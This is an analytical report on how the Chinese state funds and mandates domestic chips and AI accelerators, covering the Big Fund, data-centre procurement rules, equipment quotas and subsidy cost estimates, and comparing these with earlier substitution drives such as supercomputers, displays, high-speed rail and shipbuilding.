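The Chinese government tries to raise both the supply of domestic chips and the demand for them. It invests in companies that make chips and chipmaking tools, and it restricts which chips many buyers may install. The support for producers began earlier and has cost more, but the rules for buyers have probably shifted market share more since 2025.

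### Targets and how they turned out

The best-known target comes from Made in China 2025, an industrial plan that the State Council, China's cabinet, published in 2015. The plan called for China to supply 40% of its own core components and basic materials by 2020 and 70% by 2025. Analysts usually apply these percentages to chips, as *China's Big Fund* from DIGITIMES does.

China missed the 2020 target by a wide margin. The market-research firm IC Insights estimated that factories in China made about 16% of the chips the country used that year, by value, and that Chinese-owned companies made only about 6%. China almost certainly missed the 2025 target too, since it spent about $386 billion on imported chips in 2024, more than it spent on imported crude oil. Many of those chips are re-exported inside phones and computers, so the import total overstates what China itself consumes.

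Chinese factories did, however, increase their output from 109 billion chips in 2015 to 484 billion in 2025, according to *China's chip output jumps nearly 350% in a decade* (Wang, 2026). But a chip that costs a few cents counts as much in this total as an accelerator. Huawei's 800,000 accelerators were about one in every 600,000 chips made in China that year.

Chip exports are also an unclear measure of China's technological progress. *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles* (Ma, 2026) presents a 111% rise in chip exports, to $341 billion in the first ten months of 2026, as a sign of technological advance. Much of the increase probably comes from higher memory prices, and foreign-owned factories in China also export chips.

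By TrendForce's estimate, accelerators reached 66% in 2025, closer to 70% than chips in general, but that figure includes chips with foreign dies and memory. Progress in advanced manufacturing is expected to be slower. *China chip profits jump 18.5-fold on AI demand* (Li, 2026) gives a headline forecast of 66% self-sufficiency by 2035.

The Communist Party's October 2025 proposals for the current five-year plan (2026 to 2030) called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve decisive breakthroughs in chips and several other technologies, but set no percentage for self-sufficiency. Earlier percentage targets had caused trouble abroad, where American officials cited Made in China 2025 to justify tariffs in 2018. Numerical targets now appear in narrower plans, such as the industry ministry's goal of 9,800 exaflops of computing capacity by 2030. The energy plan for the same period covers AI's electricity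 demand for the first time, according to DIGITIMES's *China makes AI power a national priority in new five-year energy plan* (2026).

### The national chip fund

The largest single source of state money is the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, usually called the Big Fund. The government has set it up in three phases:

| Phase | Year | Registered capital (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|
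| I | 2014 | 139 |
| II | 2019 | 204 |
| III | 2024 | 344 |
| Total | | 687 |

The three phases of the Big Fund total about $100 billion at the current exchange rate, and the third phase accounts for half of that. Caixin's *China Piles $47.5 Billion Into 'Big Fund III' to Boost Chip Development* (2024) calls the fund a central part of Beijing's plan for the chip industry.

The Big Fund buys shares in companies instead of giving them grants. Chipmakers never have to repay the money, which suits a factory that may lose money for years. The fund can also sell its shares later and invest the proceeds elsewhere. In June 2026 it became the third-largest shareholder in SMIC (Cao, 2026, *China's Big Fund becomes SMIC's third-largest shareholder after record buyout*).

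Registered capital is money that shareholders promise to pay in over several years. TechNode (2024) lists 19 shareholders in the third phase, including the Ministry of Finance with 17.4% (60 billion yuan) and an arm of the China Development Bank with 10.5% (36 billion yuan). The investors also include big state-owned commercial banks, such as the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China and the Bank of China, according to Yicai's *China Sets Up Largest of Three Chip-Focused Big Funds With USD47.5 Billion*. Six state banks together promised about a third of the money. Banks normally lend against collateral and expect regular interest, so by taking shares they accept a risk that a loan officer would probably refuse.

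### Local funds, insurers, tax relief and share sales

Cities and provinces run their own chip funds, which are much smaller. Shanghai's third fund recently raised its capital from about 0.5 billion yuan to 6 billion, according to DQIndia's *Shanghai IC Fund III reportedly expands 11-fold to RMB 6bn*. In June 2026 a group led by CXMT set up another fund, worth 3.91 billion yuan. *China tech bets its chips on a US$577 million fund* (Cao, 2026) describes it as a response to tighter American controls. A CXMT subsidiary holds 30%, a Shanghai government fund 20% and an Alibaba subsidiary 10.2%, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Çinli şirketler, çip sektöründe uzun vadeli yatırım için özel sermaye fonu kurdu*. The toolmaker AMEC also has a stake.

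Beijing is also asking large financial companies for "patient capital", money that can wait many years for a return. *Chinese state-owned firms set up chip funds for long-term innovation* (Feng, 2026) links state-owned companies' new funds to this request. The insurer China Life is putting 4.999 billion yuan into a 5 billion yuan chip fund (Li, 2026, *China Life commits US$700M to semiconductor fund under Beijing's patient capital strategy*). An insurer suits the purpose fairly well because it collects premiums decades before it pays many of its claims. Still, these three funds total about 15 billion yuan, or 4% of the Big Fund's third phase.

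Tax relief reaches more companies. Under a State Council policy of August 2020, a company that makes chips at 28 nm or below and plans to operate for more than 15 years pays no corporate income tax for up to ten years. The exemption starts in the company's first profitable year, so a new factory doesn't use it up while losing money. Key chip designers are exempt for five years and then pay a reduced rate of 10%. Because tax relief does little for a company that never makes a profit, it is harder to abuse than cash paid in advance.

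Private investors supply money too, partly because regulators let loss-making companies list on Shanghai's STAR Market, a stock exchange board for technology companies. Moore Threads raised about 8 billion yuan there in December 2025 and MetaX about 4 billion, and the shares of both rose several-fold on the first day. Together they raised almost as much as the three funds above. In September 2026, Moore Threads fell by 20%, the most the exchange allows in a day, when early investors became free to sell some of their stock, according to a headline listed beside 观察者网's report on chip prices. High share prices depend partly on the expectation that Beijing will keep Nvidia out.

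### Rules and cheap power for data centres

State funding lets the Chinese government influence which chips data centres buy. Reuters' *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centers, sources say* (November 2025) reported that regulators had told new data centre projects with any state funding to use only domestic AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign chips already installed or cancel plans to buy them. Regulators would decide on projects further along case by case. Reuters' sources did not know whether the guidance applied nationwide.

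The rule could affect much of the market, because most Chinese data centres have received state funding. AI data centres have attracted more than $100 billion of it since 2021, by Reuters' count of government tenders. One private developer in the north-west had to suspend a project that would have used Nvidia chips. The government used a similar method in 2023, when it banned products of the American memory maker Micron from critical infrastructure. Two years later Micron decided to stop selling server chips in China.

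Companies that build with their own money have more freedom, but *China chip substitution accelerates as chill effect looms* (Liu, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Beijing was directly pressing the large AI companies to use more local chips. Beijing's control over H200 imports gives that pressure some force.

*A massive Chinese AI infrastructure push may lock Nvidia and AMD out* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a $295 billion plan for a national network of data centres that would run mostly on domestic chips. Officials also want to join the country's computing centres into a single grid that users can draw on like electricity. In *National computing grid to become 'public utility'*, Zhang (2026) expects this to take decades. A working grid could make the idle centres built in 2023 and 2024 more useful, at least for jobs that do not need thousands of closely linked chips.

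Domestic chips use more electricity, so several provinces subsidise the power. TechChannel News' *China cuts data centre energy costs to rev up homegrown chip adoption* cites industry experts who say Chinese chips consume 30% to 50% more power than Nvidia's H20. Il Sole 24 Ore reports that after technology companies complained, Gansu, Guizhou, Inner Mongolia and other provinces offered to cut large data centres' electricity bills by up to half if they use domestic chips. Semafor's *China slashes big data centers' electric bills* (2025) also attributes the subsidies to local governments.

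If the 30% to 50% extra consumption is for the same amount of work, a data centre with the full discount pays 25% to 35% less for power than it would with H20s at the normal price. But electricity costs little compared with the chip itself. An Ascend 950DT that draws 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the rest of the system, would use about $740 of electricity a year at $56 per megawatt-hour, a price that Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* gives for some Chinese regions in 2025. Halving that bill for five years would save about $1,800, equivalent to a discount of 5% to 9% on a chip that costs between $20,000 and $37,000.

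### Quotas for domestic tools

Reuters' *China reportedly mandates 50% domestic equipment rule for chipmakers* (2025) describes an unpublished rule under which chipmakers that want state approval to build or expand a factory must show, through their purchasing tenders, that at least half of the equipment will be Chinese. Authorities usually reject applications that fall short and would like the share to reach 100% eventually.

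The export controls had already pushed chipmakers to try Chinese machines where they could no longer buy foreign ones. The quota pushes them to do so even where foreign machines are still available. This helps Chinese toolmakers, who can find many of a new machine's faults only on a working production line. One of Reuters' sources said the quota had sped up Naura's work on etching tools.

Authorities relax the quota for advanced production lines, which matter most for AI chips. The quota has also done little for lithography so far. State-linked organisations placed a record 421 orders for domestic lithography machines and parts in 2025, worth about 850 million yuan in total, or about 2 million yuan (less than $300,000) per order. An advanced DUV machine costs tens of millions of dollars, so most of the orders must have been for parts or simple equipment.

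The quotas appear to have achieved more by number of machines than by value. Chinese toolmakers supplied 35% of the machines installed at Chinese fabs in 2025, as Wang (2026) reported in *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs*. By value, they had only about 23% of purchases, according to 이 (2026) in *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'*. If both figures cover the same machines, the average Chinese tool cost a little over half as much as the average foreign one. Lithography machines, which China mostly imports, account for some of the difference.

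The flash-memory maker YMTC plans to go further and wants up to 70% of the equipment in its fourth factory to be Chinese, according to Wang (2026) in *YMTC targets up to 70% Chinese tools for new NAND fab*. But advanced flash memory still depends on some foreign equipment, as Li (2026) points out in *China's YMTC targets 70% domestic chipmaking tools*.

### Huawei as coordinator

President Xi Jinping has called for a "whole nation" effort to build a self-sufficient chip industry, and Huawei connects many parts of that industry. Huawei helped create the toolmaker SiCarrier, which Shenzhen's city government finances, and it has priority access to SMIC's advanced capacity.

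This arrangement solves a problem that separate subsidies would not. A toolmaker won't spend years on a machine unless a foundry has promised to buy it, but a foundry won't design a process around a machine that doesn't exist. Huawei designs chips, buys wafers and works with the toolmakers, so it can make the commitments on both sides. This puts its competitors at a disadvantage. Alibaba and Cambricon compete with Huawei for customers while waiting behind it for wafers, and they have good reason not to show their designs to suppliers close to Huawei. If Huawei makes a wrong technical choice, much of the industry is likely to follow it.

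### The military as a buyer

BIS has justified its controls partly by the Chinese military's use of AI chips. *Silicon Twist* (Fedasiuk, Elmgren and Lu, 2022), the best public study of military purchases, searched tens of thousands of public purchasing records from 2020. It found that military units and state-owned defence companies had awarded 24 contracts for AI chips. The contracts named 97 individual chips, nearly all designed by American companies such as Nvidia and Intel. The study found no public order for a high-end Chinese AI chip from Huawei or its domestic rivals.

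The study relies on public records, which leave out secret purchases, and it covers 2020, before the United States restricted AI chip exports to China as a whole. The military may have changed course since. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a research group in Washington, found that more military contractors were claiming in 2025 to use only domestic hardware, such as Huawei's chips, though contractors have an incentive to claim this whether or not it is true.

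Even if every military unit now buys Chinese chips, the direct effect on Huawei's sales is probably small. DeepSeek's order for 160,000 chips is more than a thousand times larger than all the purchases in the 2022 study combined. The military matters more as a reason for the policy, since an army cannot safely depend on an adversary for its computers.

### The infant-industry argument

Economists call the usual justification for such measures the infant-industry argument. Alexander Hamilton made an early version of it for American factories in 1791, and the German economist Friedrich List developed it in the nineteenth century. It runs as follows:

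1. A company's costs fall as it gains experience, because its workers and engineers learn to waste less.
2. Foreign rivals started earlier and have already cut their costs, so buyers have no reason to choose a newcomer's dearer or worse product.
3. The government limits foreign competition for a time, and buyers have to use the domestic product.
4. These protected sales pay for learning, and costs fall.
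5. Once the domestic product can compete, the government removes the protection.

John Stuart Mill accepted the argument only for industries that could eventually survive without help. Charles Bastable later added that the eventual gains must exceed the losses buyers suffer in the meantime. Many economists also require a reason why private investors won't finance the learning themselves. For example, rivals can copy what a pioneer has learned, so the pioneer keeps only part of the benefit.

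The copying condition fits Chinese accelerators quite well. On 1 December 2026 DeepSeek published the production code it uses to run models on the Ascend 950DT, along with its settings and performance data, according to 鉅亨網's *昇騰950DT*. Other Ascend users can now use work that DeepSeek paid for, so state support for such work can make sense even if no single company would earn its money back.

It is harder to say whether Chinese accelerators could pass Mill's test, because that depends on how fast their costs fall. In *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, Irwin and Klenow (1994) found that each doubling of a memory chip maker's cumulative output cut its costs by about 20%, but that little of the learning carried over from one generation of chips to the next. A company that plans a new accelerator every year may therefore benefit less from experience, although the Ascend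 950 and 960 will use the same SMIC process, so the foundry's experience should carry over.

Nvidia and TSMC are also still learning, and they gain more experience each year because they sell far more chips. A protected industry has to learn faster than its rivals to catch up, but Huawei sells into a much smaller market.

### What a price subsidy would cost

Comparing Huawei's 950DT with Nvidia's B300 gives an estimate of what protection costs. By Epoch AI's figures, the B300 costs $40,000 and performs 13.5 quadrillion FP4 operations per second, or about $2,960 per quadrillion. The 950DT performs 2 quadrillion, so it would have to sell for about $5,900 to match the B300's arithmetic per dollar. Epoch AI assumes a price of $20,000, which is about $14,100 more. Covering that difference for the 320,000 chips Epoch AI expects in 2026 would cost about $4.5 billion.

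The result depends heavily on the price of the 950DT, for which there are at least three figures. AsiaAI.FYI's *DeepSeek's Huawei Order* (2026) puts DeepSeek's whole order at $2.56 billion, or $16,000 per chip. Reuters reported a price more than twice as high in September, about $37,300.

| Price of a 950DT | Cost of matching the B300's arithmetic per dollar | Cost of matching its memory bandwidth per dollar |
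|---|---|---|
| $16,000 | $3.2 billion | none |
| $20,000 | $4.5 billion | none |
| $37,300 | $10.0 billion | $5.5 billion |

Power and software add to the cost. About 47,000 B300s could match the arithmetic of 320,000 950DTs while drawing roughly 385 megawatts less. At $56 per megawatt-hour, the 950DTs' extra electricity would cost about $190 million a year. Software is harder to price. Tests suggested that the share of its specified speed the 910C achieved was roughly three-quarters of the H100's share. If the same were true of the 950DT against the B300, the matching price would fall to about $4,400, and the subsidy at a price of $20,000 would be $5 billion instead of $4.5 billion.

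China can afford these sums. The middle estimate is about a tenth of the capital of the Big Fund's third phase, and the highest is about a fifth. But the subsidy would recur every year and grow with Huawei's output, and the fund has to support the whole industry for many years.

Learning could shrink the bill, though slowly. If Huawei's price fell in line with its costs, this is how much cumulative output would have to grow for the chip to get from $20,000 to $5,900:

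| Fall in cost with each doubling of output | Doublings needed | Growth in cumulative output |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.5 | about 3,000 times |
| 20% | 5.5 | 44 times |
| 30% | 3.4 | 11 times |

At the 20% rate and starting from 320,000 chips, Huawei would have to make about 14 million. Nvidia would keep improving its chips in the meantime. If Rubin sold for $60,000, a price assumed here for illustration, the 950DT would have to cost about $3,400 to match its performance per dollar.

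No official pays this subsidy today, and Chinese buyers may not need one, because they can't legally buy a B300 at $40,000. According to 鉅亨網, analysts at the investment firm Bernstein calculated in December 2026 that, at the prices Chinese buyers face, a Huawei rack earns back its cost in 11.4 months and an Nvidia system in 18.1. The calculation covers running models after DeepSeek tuned its software for Huawei's chips. The $4.5 billion is therefore better understood as part of China's loss from being cut off from Nvidia's best chips. Buyers bear that loss through higher prices and less computing power, whether or not the government ever compensates them.

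### What money can and cannot buy

A price subsidy would not increase chip production in 2026, because Huawei already sells every chip it can make and memory supply limits its output. The subsidy would only lengthen the queue of buyers or let Huawei and its memory suppliers charge more.

Beijing has enough money to buy more domestic accelerators than are available. If a third of the $295 billion data-centre plan went on 950DTs at $37,300 each, it would buy about 2.6 million chips, eight times Epoch AI's estimate for 2026.

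Money is more effective earlier in the supply chain, where it can pay for DRAM factories, etching machines, engineers' salaries and years of losses. It can also buy smuggled memory, but China cannot legally buy EUV machines or restricted HBM, and more money would do little to shorten SMIC's long production cycle.

Even if state money greatly increases Huawei's output, the company may fall further behind Nvidia. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank that supports the export controls, tested what it called very aggressive assumptions, in which Huawei makes 800,000 AI chips in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. Huawei's total computing power would still fall from 5% of Nvidia's to 2%, because Nvidia would also improve its chips and make more of them.

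### Failed projects and corruption

Some state-backed projects produced no chips. Wuhan Hongxin Semiconductor Manufacturing started in 2017 with a plan to spend 128 billion yuan on factories for 14 nm and 7 nm chips. Its founders had no record in chipmaking, but a district government in Wuhan backed them, and they hired Chiang Shang-yi, a former research chief at TSMC, as chief executive. The company bought an advanced ASML lithography machine and used it as collateral for a bank loan. It ran out of money in 2020, and the district took it over. By early 2021 the company had told its remaining staff to leave.

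*Outlook*, a magazine of the state news agency Xinhua, counted six large chip projects in five provinces that stalled within little more than a year. In October 2020 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main planning agency, complained of companies entering the industry without experience, technology or skilled staff, and warned that officials who backed such projects would be held responsible. Local officials had competed to attract chip factories, and few could judge whether a plan was realistic.

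Fujian Jinhua, a state-backed memory maker, failed for a different reason. It had the money and the factory building, but it could not replace the American equipment that the US government cut it off from in October 2018. Its foreign suppliers withdrew their engineers before the factory reached volume production.

Tsinghua Unigroup's collapse involved more money and had a more mixed result. The company, which Tsinghua University controlled through a subsidiary, borrowed heavily to buy and build chip businesses and failed to repay a 1.3 billion yuan bond in November 2020. New owners took it over after a court-led restructuring. In 2025 a court gave its former chairman, Zhao Weiguo, a suspended death sentence for corruption. Investors lost money on the group, but YMTC, a chipmaker it had built up, survived and is now China's leading maker of flash memory and one of the main customers for Chinese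 chipmaking tools.

In July 2022, anti-corruption investigators announced that they were investigating Ding Wenwu, who ran the Big Fund, and several people at Sino IC Capital, the company that managed the fund's investments. Pan noted in the South China Morning Post that Beijing still launched the fund's third and largest phase in 2024.

Nobody outside the government can say what share of the money was wasted, because the fund doesn't publish full accounts of its investments. The known failures were mostly at companies run by newcomers or expanded through debt, while SMIC and YMTC, which also relied on state money, kept growing. Giving more of the money to proven companies should reduce the risk of another failure like Hongxin, but it also gives the state fewer alternatives if one of those companies falls behind.

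## How earlier substitution drives turned out

Chinese companies have replaced foreign suppliers in several industries. It took them about five years in car batteries and well over ten in display panels, and they have barely begun in airliners. The closest case to AI accelerators is the processors in Chinese supercomputers, because the United States stopped selling those chips to China too.

### The 2015 ban and Sunway TaihuLight

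The Tianhe-2 supercomputer in Guangzhou led the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, from 2013 until 2016. It reached 34 petaflops (quadrillion operations per second) on Linpack, the ranking's test, in which a computer solves a very large set of equations. Intel made both its main processors and its accelerators, called Xeon Phi. TOP500's *Uncle Sam Shocks Intel With a Ban on Xeon Supercomputers in China* describes a plan to double the machine in 2015, to a peak of up to 110 petaflops, by adding more of the same parts.

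The US government prevented this upgrade. The Commerce Department told Intel in August 2014 that it needed a licence for such sales and then refused to grant one, according to The Register's *US govt bans Intel from selling chips to China's supercomputer boffins* (2015). In February 2015 the department put four Chinese institutions on a blocked list, including Tianhe-2's developer and its host, over concerns about nuclear research. In June 2016 another Chinese machine, Sunway TaihuLight in Wuxi, took first place with 93 petaflops, using only Chinese processors.

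China started work on replacing Intel's chips years before the 16 months that the switch seems to have taken. Feldman (2016), in *China Tops Supercomputer Rankings with New 93-Petaflop Machine*, judged that the ban probably had no effect on TaihuLight's timetable, because the machine was already due to get Chinese processors. The state research centre that developed it had used its third-generation ShenWei processor in a smaller machine in 2011, then spent five years on that processor's successor. TaihuLight came about ten years after the first ShenWei chip.

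Tianhe-2's upgrade is a better measure of how quickly China could replace a banned part. China's National University of Defense Technology designed the Matrix-2000 accelerator to replace the Xeon Phi. In HPCwire's *China's Tianhe-2A Will Use Proprietary Accelerator* (2017), computer scientist and TOP500 co-founder Jack Dongarra said this took about two years. The university had hoped to finish by 2016, but in September 2017 the upgrade was only a quarter complete. The new peak was 95 petaflops instead of 110, and every server still had two Intel processors beside its two Chinese accelerators.

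Dongarra thought the Matrix-2000 was roughly equal to Intel's then-current Xeon Phi and called the result impressive. Its specified speed was lower, at 2.5 teraflops (trillion operations per second) against up to 3.5 for the Xeon Phi. Still, two years was a short time to develop a new chip and its software.

### Why one machine is a weak guide

TaihuLight needed only 40,960 processors, or about 820 wafers assuming 50 good chips per wafer. The Ascend 950s that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026 need about 43,000 wafers. TaihuLight's chip also used a 28 nm process, which is much easier to run with DUV machines than SMIC's N+3. A poor yield would have raised TaihuLight's cost a little, but Huawei's yield determines how many accelerators it can make.

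The designers also economized on memory speed, which is not an option for AI accelerators because models depend on it when generating answers. Dongarra, in *International HPC Activities*, calculated that the chip could perform about 22 operations in the time it took to read one byte, compared with about 7 for Intel's Xeon Phi. Slow memory has little effect on Linpack scores because the test consists mostly of arithmetic. On HPCG, a test closer to real scientific programs, TaihuLight reached 0.3% of its peak speed. Nvidia's P100, an accelerator from the same year, read its memory about five times as fast as the Chinese chip.

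Software was a third difference, perhaps the most important one for Huawei. Programs from other machines ran on TaihuLight without changes, but slowly, because they used only its few control cores. Ten people rewrote a climate model to use the other cores, and it grew from 20,000 lines of code to 100,000. The centre in Wuxi had 20 staff to help users with such work. A government can pay for that when it owns one machine and chooses the programs, but a cloud company has thousands of customers who bring their own.

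TaihuLight cost 1.8 billion yuan (about $280 million at the time), including the building and the software, and the state was the only customer. Its processor was never widely used in commercial data centres. In November 2015, before TaihuLight topped the TOP500, 108 of the 109 Chinese systems on the list used American processor technology, and TaihuLight did little to reduce that reliance.

China repeated the feat in 2026. LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen, took first place in June with 2.198 exaflops on Linpack and still held it in November, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). It uses Chinese-designed processors and no separate accelerators. On a test that uses shorter numbers, as AI does, it came fourth, at less than half the speed of the American machine El Capitan, according to Tom's Hardware's *China tops the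 list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth*. Dongarra's *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (2026) gives its peak as 11 exaflops at 16 bits, and DeepSeek's planned cluster of 160,000 Ascend 950DTs would do about eight times as much. Nobody has disclosed which foundry makes LineShine's processors, so the machine is also weak evidence on whether China can do without foreign suppliers.

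### Display panels

Display panels are the best-documented large success, and they took much longer. BOE, now China's largest panel maker, bought the liquid-crystal display (LCD) business of Korea's Hynix in 2003 and opened a modern factory in Beijing two years later. *Comments to the USITC* (2025), by ITIF, an American think tank very critical of Chinese subsidies, puts China's share of world LCD production at zero in 2004 and 72% in 2024. BOE probably reached the technical frontier in late 2017, when it opened the world's first factory to cut panels from glass sheets about three metres wide.

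The purchase gave BOE engineers, patents and a working production line. Chinese panel makers could also buy the same Japanese lithography machines as their rivals. Nellis of Reuters cites a Pamir Consulting study that put state subsidies at 50% to 70% of investment costs. BOE's newest factory for OLED panels, the thinner type used in expensive phones, cost 63 billion yuan, according to Xinhua's *글로벌 시장 점유율 50% 돌파...中 신형 디스플레이 '대형화·첨단화' 속도* (2026). At the same subsidy rate, the state would have paid 32 to 44 billion yuan for that plant, though nobody has published the actual figure.

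China gained part of its LCD market share because competitors withdrew. ITIF says that Japanese companies stopped investing in LCDs around 2010. The same is now happening in car displays, where Chinese companies' share of world shipments rose from 28.1% in 2019 to 56.6% in 2025. 金融界's *Omdia：预计2026下半年中国面板厂商将占全球汽车显示屏出货量的65%* (2026) reports a forecast by the research firm Omdia that the number of production lines outside mainland China using the most common technologies for these displays will fall from seven in 2026 to three in 2028. Owners close or sell older LCD lines because the returns are low. Nvidia's data-centre revenue more than doubled in a year, so Chinese accelerator makers cannot expect Nvidia to leave the market for lack of profit.

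Chinese makers of OLED panels still trail their South Korean rivals in some areas despite a high share of production. Ezell (2024), in *How Innovative Is China in the Display Industry?*, puts the Chinese share above 50%, but Tsai (2026), in *China's OLED expansion narrows South Korea's auto, IT panel lead*, finds South Korea still ahead in panels for phones and televisions. TechNews (2026), in *行動 OLED 獲利兩樣情 僅兩大韓廠賺錢中廠全虧*, reported that only the two Korean makers of OLED panels for mobile devices made a profit in the first quarter of 2026, while all five Chinese makers lost money despite a jump in shipments.

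### Memory chips and mature-node chips

China's best result in chips is probably flash memory. YMTC started in 2016, about four years behind its foreign rivals. By 2022 it was selling chips with more than 200 layers of memory cells, around the same time as Samsung and Micron. Adding layers depends mostly on etching deep holes and depositing thin films, and much less on printing very fine lines. YMTC could buy American machines for both etching and deposition until Washington restricted sales in late 2022. Since then it has had to find Chinese replacements, and its progress has been slower.

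CXMT also started in 2016. It obtained patents and designs from Qimonda, a bankrupt German memory maker, and sold its first chips in 2019. CXMT took a decade to become the world's fourth-largest DRAM maker. Its trouble with HBM suggests that matching the leaders' best products takes longer than matching their ordinary ones.

China's foundries have done well with mature-node chips, the older kinds used in cars, appliances and power supplies. SMIC began producing 28 nm chips in 2015, about four years after TSMC. Hsiao (2026) writes in *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one* that in the first half of 2026 Chinese foundries filled their factories, raised prices and made money, largely by selling to Chinese customers. China still lags in lithography, the best measuring equipment and the most advanced processes. A latecomer can eventually catch up at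 28 nm because those chips are no harder to make today than they were in 2011, but the process that Nvidia uses changes every two years or so.

### Trains, batteries and an airliner

High-speed rail had a single customer, the Ministry of Railways, with strong bargaining power. In 2004 it invited bids for 140 fast trains and required foreign makers to work with a Chinese partner and hand over technology. Kawasaki of Japan, Alstom of France and Bombardier of Canada accepted, and Siemens of Germany joined a year later. Chinese factories were building most of the trains within about three years, and Chinese-designed trains arrived between 2010 and 2017. Japan had opened its first high-speed line in 1964, but fast trains improved so slowly that China closed the 40-year gap in about a decade.

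Car batteries resemble today's accelerator policy more closely. From 2015 the industry ministry published a list of approved battery makers that left out the big Korean and Japanese companies, and carmakers that wanted electric-car subsidies had good reason to buy from the list. CATL, a Chinese company founded only in 2011, became the world's largest maker of car batteries in 2017. The government dropped the list in 2019, and CATL kept its lead. Supporters of infant-industry protection say it should work this way, with protection ending once the industry can compete.

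Batteries differ from AI chips in important ways, though. CATL grew out of a phone-battery company that belonged to a Japanese group, and it could buy Japanese and Korean machines. A carmaker also lost little by using a slightly worse battery, whereas an AI company that has to use weaker accelerators falls behind foreign competitors whose models its customers can compare with its own.

The C919, a passenger jet from the state-owned company COMAC, is the slowest of the Chinese cases. COMAC started work on it in 2008, first flew it in 2017 and delivered the first one to an airline at the end of 2022. Its engines come from CFM, a joint venture of America's GE and France's Safran, and many other systems are also foreign. COMAC planned to deliver 75 aircraft in 2025, cut the target to 25 and missed that too, while Airbus delivers hundreds of comparable jets a year. Scott Kennedy of CSIS estimated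 in 2020 that state support had totaled $49 billion to $72 billion.

Foreign parts allowed COMAC to build an aircraft but left it dependent on foreign suppliers. Washington suspended the export licences for the engine technology for several weeks in 2025, and a Chinese engine is still being tested. Huawei similarly relied on Taiwanese dies and Korean memory for the Ascend 910C, but it could stockpile them, which COMAC mostly could not do with its parts.

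### Korean memory chips and Soviet mainframes

Samsung entered the DRAM business in 1983, about four years behind the leaders. It bought a chip design from Micron and manufacturing technology from Sharp, hired Korean engineers who had worked in the United States, and equipped its factories with American and Japanese machines. The rest of the Samsung group covered several years of losses. In 1992, nine years after entering the business, Samsung developed the first 64-megabit DRAM and became the world's largest DRAM maker.

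Samsung's customers were mostly American computer makers, who could buy Japanese chips if Samsung's were bad. Samsung was also lucky that a 1986 trade agreement between the United States and Japan raised the price of Japanese chips just as Samsung was increasing production.

The Soviet Union had no such access. In 1967 its government decided to build computers compatible with IBM's System/360, which had reached customers two years earlier, so that Soviet users could run IBM's software. Engineers worked from documents and machines obtained without IBM's consent, and Western export controls kept out most chipmaking equipment. The first models appeared around 1972, when IBM was already selling the next generation.

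The copies became the standard mainframes of the Soviet Union and its allies, so the programme succeeded by market share. By most estimates the technical gap was still around ten years in the late 1980s. Ministries allocated the computers and factories earned bonuses for the number they built, so factories had little reason to make them fast or reliable. Copying also tied Soviet designers to decisions that IBM had made years earlier. Huawei has avoided part of this problem by designing its own chips, but this means it has to persuade programmers to leave Nvidia's software.

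### What the shipbuilding subsidies bought

Most of these stories leave out the cost, because governments rarely publish their subsidies. Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur (2025), in *Industrial Policy Implementation*, found a way to estimate it for Chinese shipbuilding. China built less than 10% of the world's ships around 2000. The government made shipbuilding a strategic industry in its plan for 2006 to 2010, and within a few years China had overtaken Japan and South Korea. The economists worked in four steps:

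1. They collected data on individual shipyards' output and equipment, and on ship prices, from 1998 to 2014.
2. They built a model in which each yard decides how many ships to build, how much to invest and whether to close, while outsiders decide whether to open new yards.
3. They estimated what costs would explain those decisions, before and after the policy began, and compared them with costs abroad where they could. They treated an otherwise unexplained fall in Chinese costs as a subsidy.
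4. They took the subsidies out of the model and ran it again, to see how the industry would have developed without them.

The total came to 624 billion yuan in the prices of 2000, or $91 billion:

| Type of subsidy | Example | Billion yuan | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | cheap land for new yards | 431 | 69% |
| Production | cheap steel, loans to ship buyers | 156 | 25% |
| Investment | cheap long-term loans | 37 | 6% |

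The policy raised investment in Chinese shipbuilding by 140% and China's world market share by more than 40%. About 70% of the expansion was business taken from Japan and South Korea. But Chinese shipbuilders' lifetime profits rose by only about 112 billion yuan, or 18% of what the state spent. Entry subsidies were the most wasteful because they attracted small, inefficient yards, many of which stood idle after ship prices collapsed in the financial crisis. Production and investment subsidies raised the industry's revenue by 153% of their cost, so they did much better if the goal was sales.

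With this method, anything else that cut Chinese costs after 2006, such as better management, would look like a subsidy. The economists acknowledge caveats but argue that no other approach is possible without data on the subsidies themselves.

They also looked for benefits outside shipbuilding. More ships made freight about 6% cheaper, which they roughly estimate added $144 billion a year to China's trade. The subsidies cost $11.3 billion a year, but the two figures do not give a rate of return because extra trade is not the same as extra income. They found no evidence that shipyards learned from one another's experience.

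Cheap ships helped Chinese exporters, but keeping out Nvidia's H200 accelerator currently makes computing power scarcer and more expensive for Chinese AI companies. Learning from production is a stronger reason for state support in chips than in ships, since Irwin and Klenow measured large gains from experience in memory chips. China's support for accelerators also goes largely to a few proven firms such as SMIC, an approach consistent with the shipbuilding results, although local governments made the mistake of subsidising new entrants such as Hongxin.

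### Do subsidies make Chinese companies more productive?

*Picking Winners?* (Branstetter, Li and Ren, 2022) examines subsidies across nearly all industries. Since 2007, companies on China's stock exchanges have had to report the cash subsidies they receive. The total rose from $4 billion in 2007 to $29 billion in 2018. Research assistants labelled 10,000 entries by purpose by hand, and Google's BERT language model classified the rest.

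To measure productivity, they estimated for each industry how a company's sales depend on its inputs:

y = α + βl + γk + δm + ε

Here y is sales, l the number of workers, k total assets and m spending on materials, all in logarithms. The term ε is productivity, the part of sales that the inputs do not explain. A company with a positive ε sells more than a typical company in its industry would with the same inputs.

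One study compared Chinese companies' productivity before and after they received subsidies. Less productive companies tended to get more money, and their productivity grew more slowly afterwards. Subsidies for research or better equipment did no better than others. Subsidized companies did employ more people, at least for a while. Stanford SCCEI's *Do Government Subsidies Promote Productivity Growth in China?*, a summary of the study, adds that employment later declined, possibly because some companies had manipulated their numbers to get the money.

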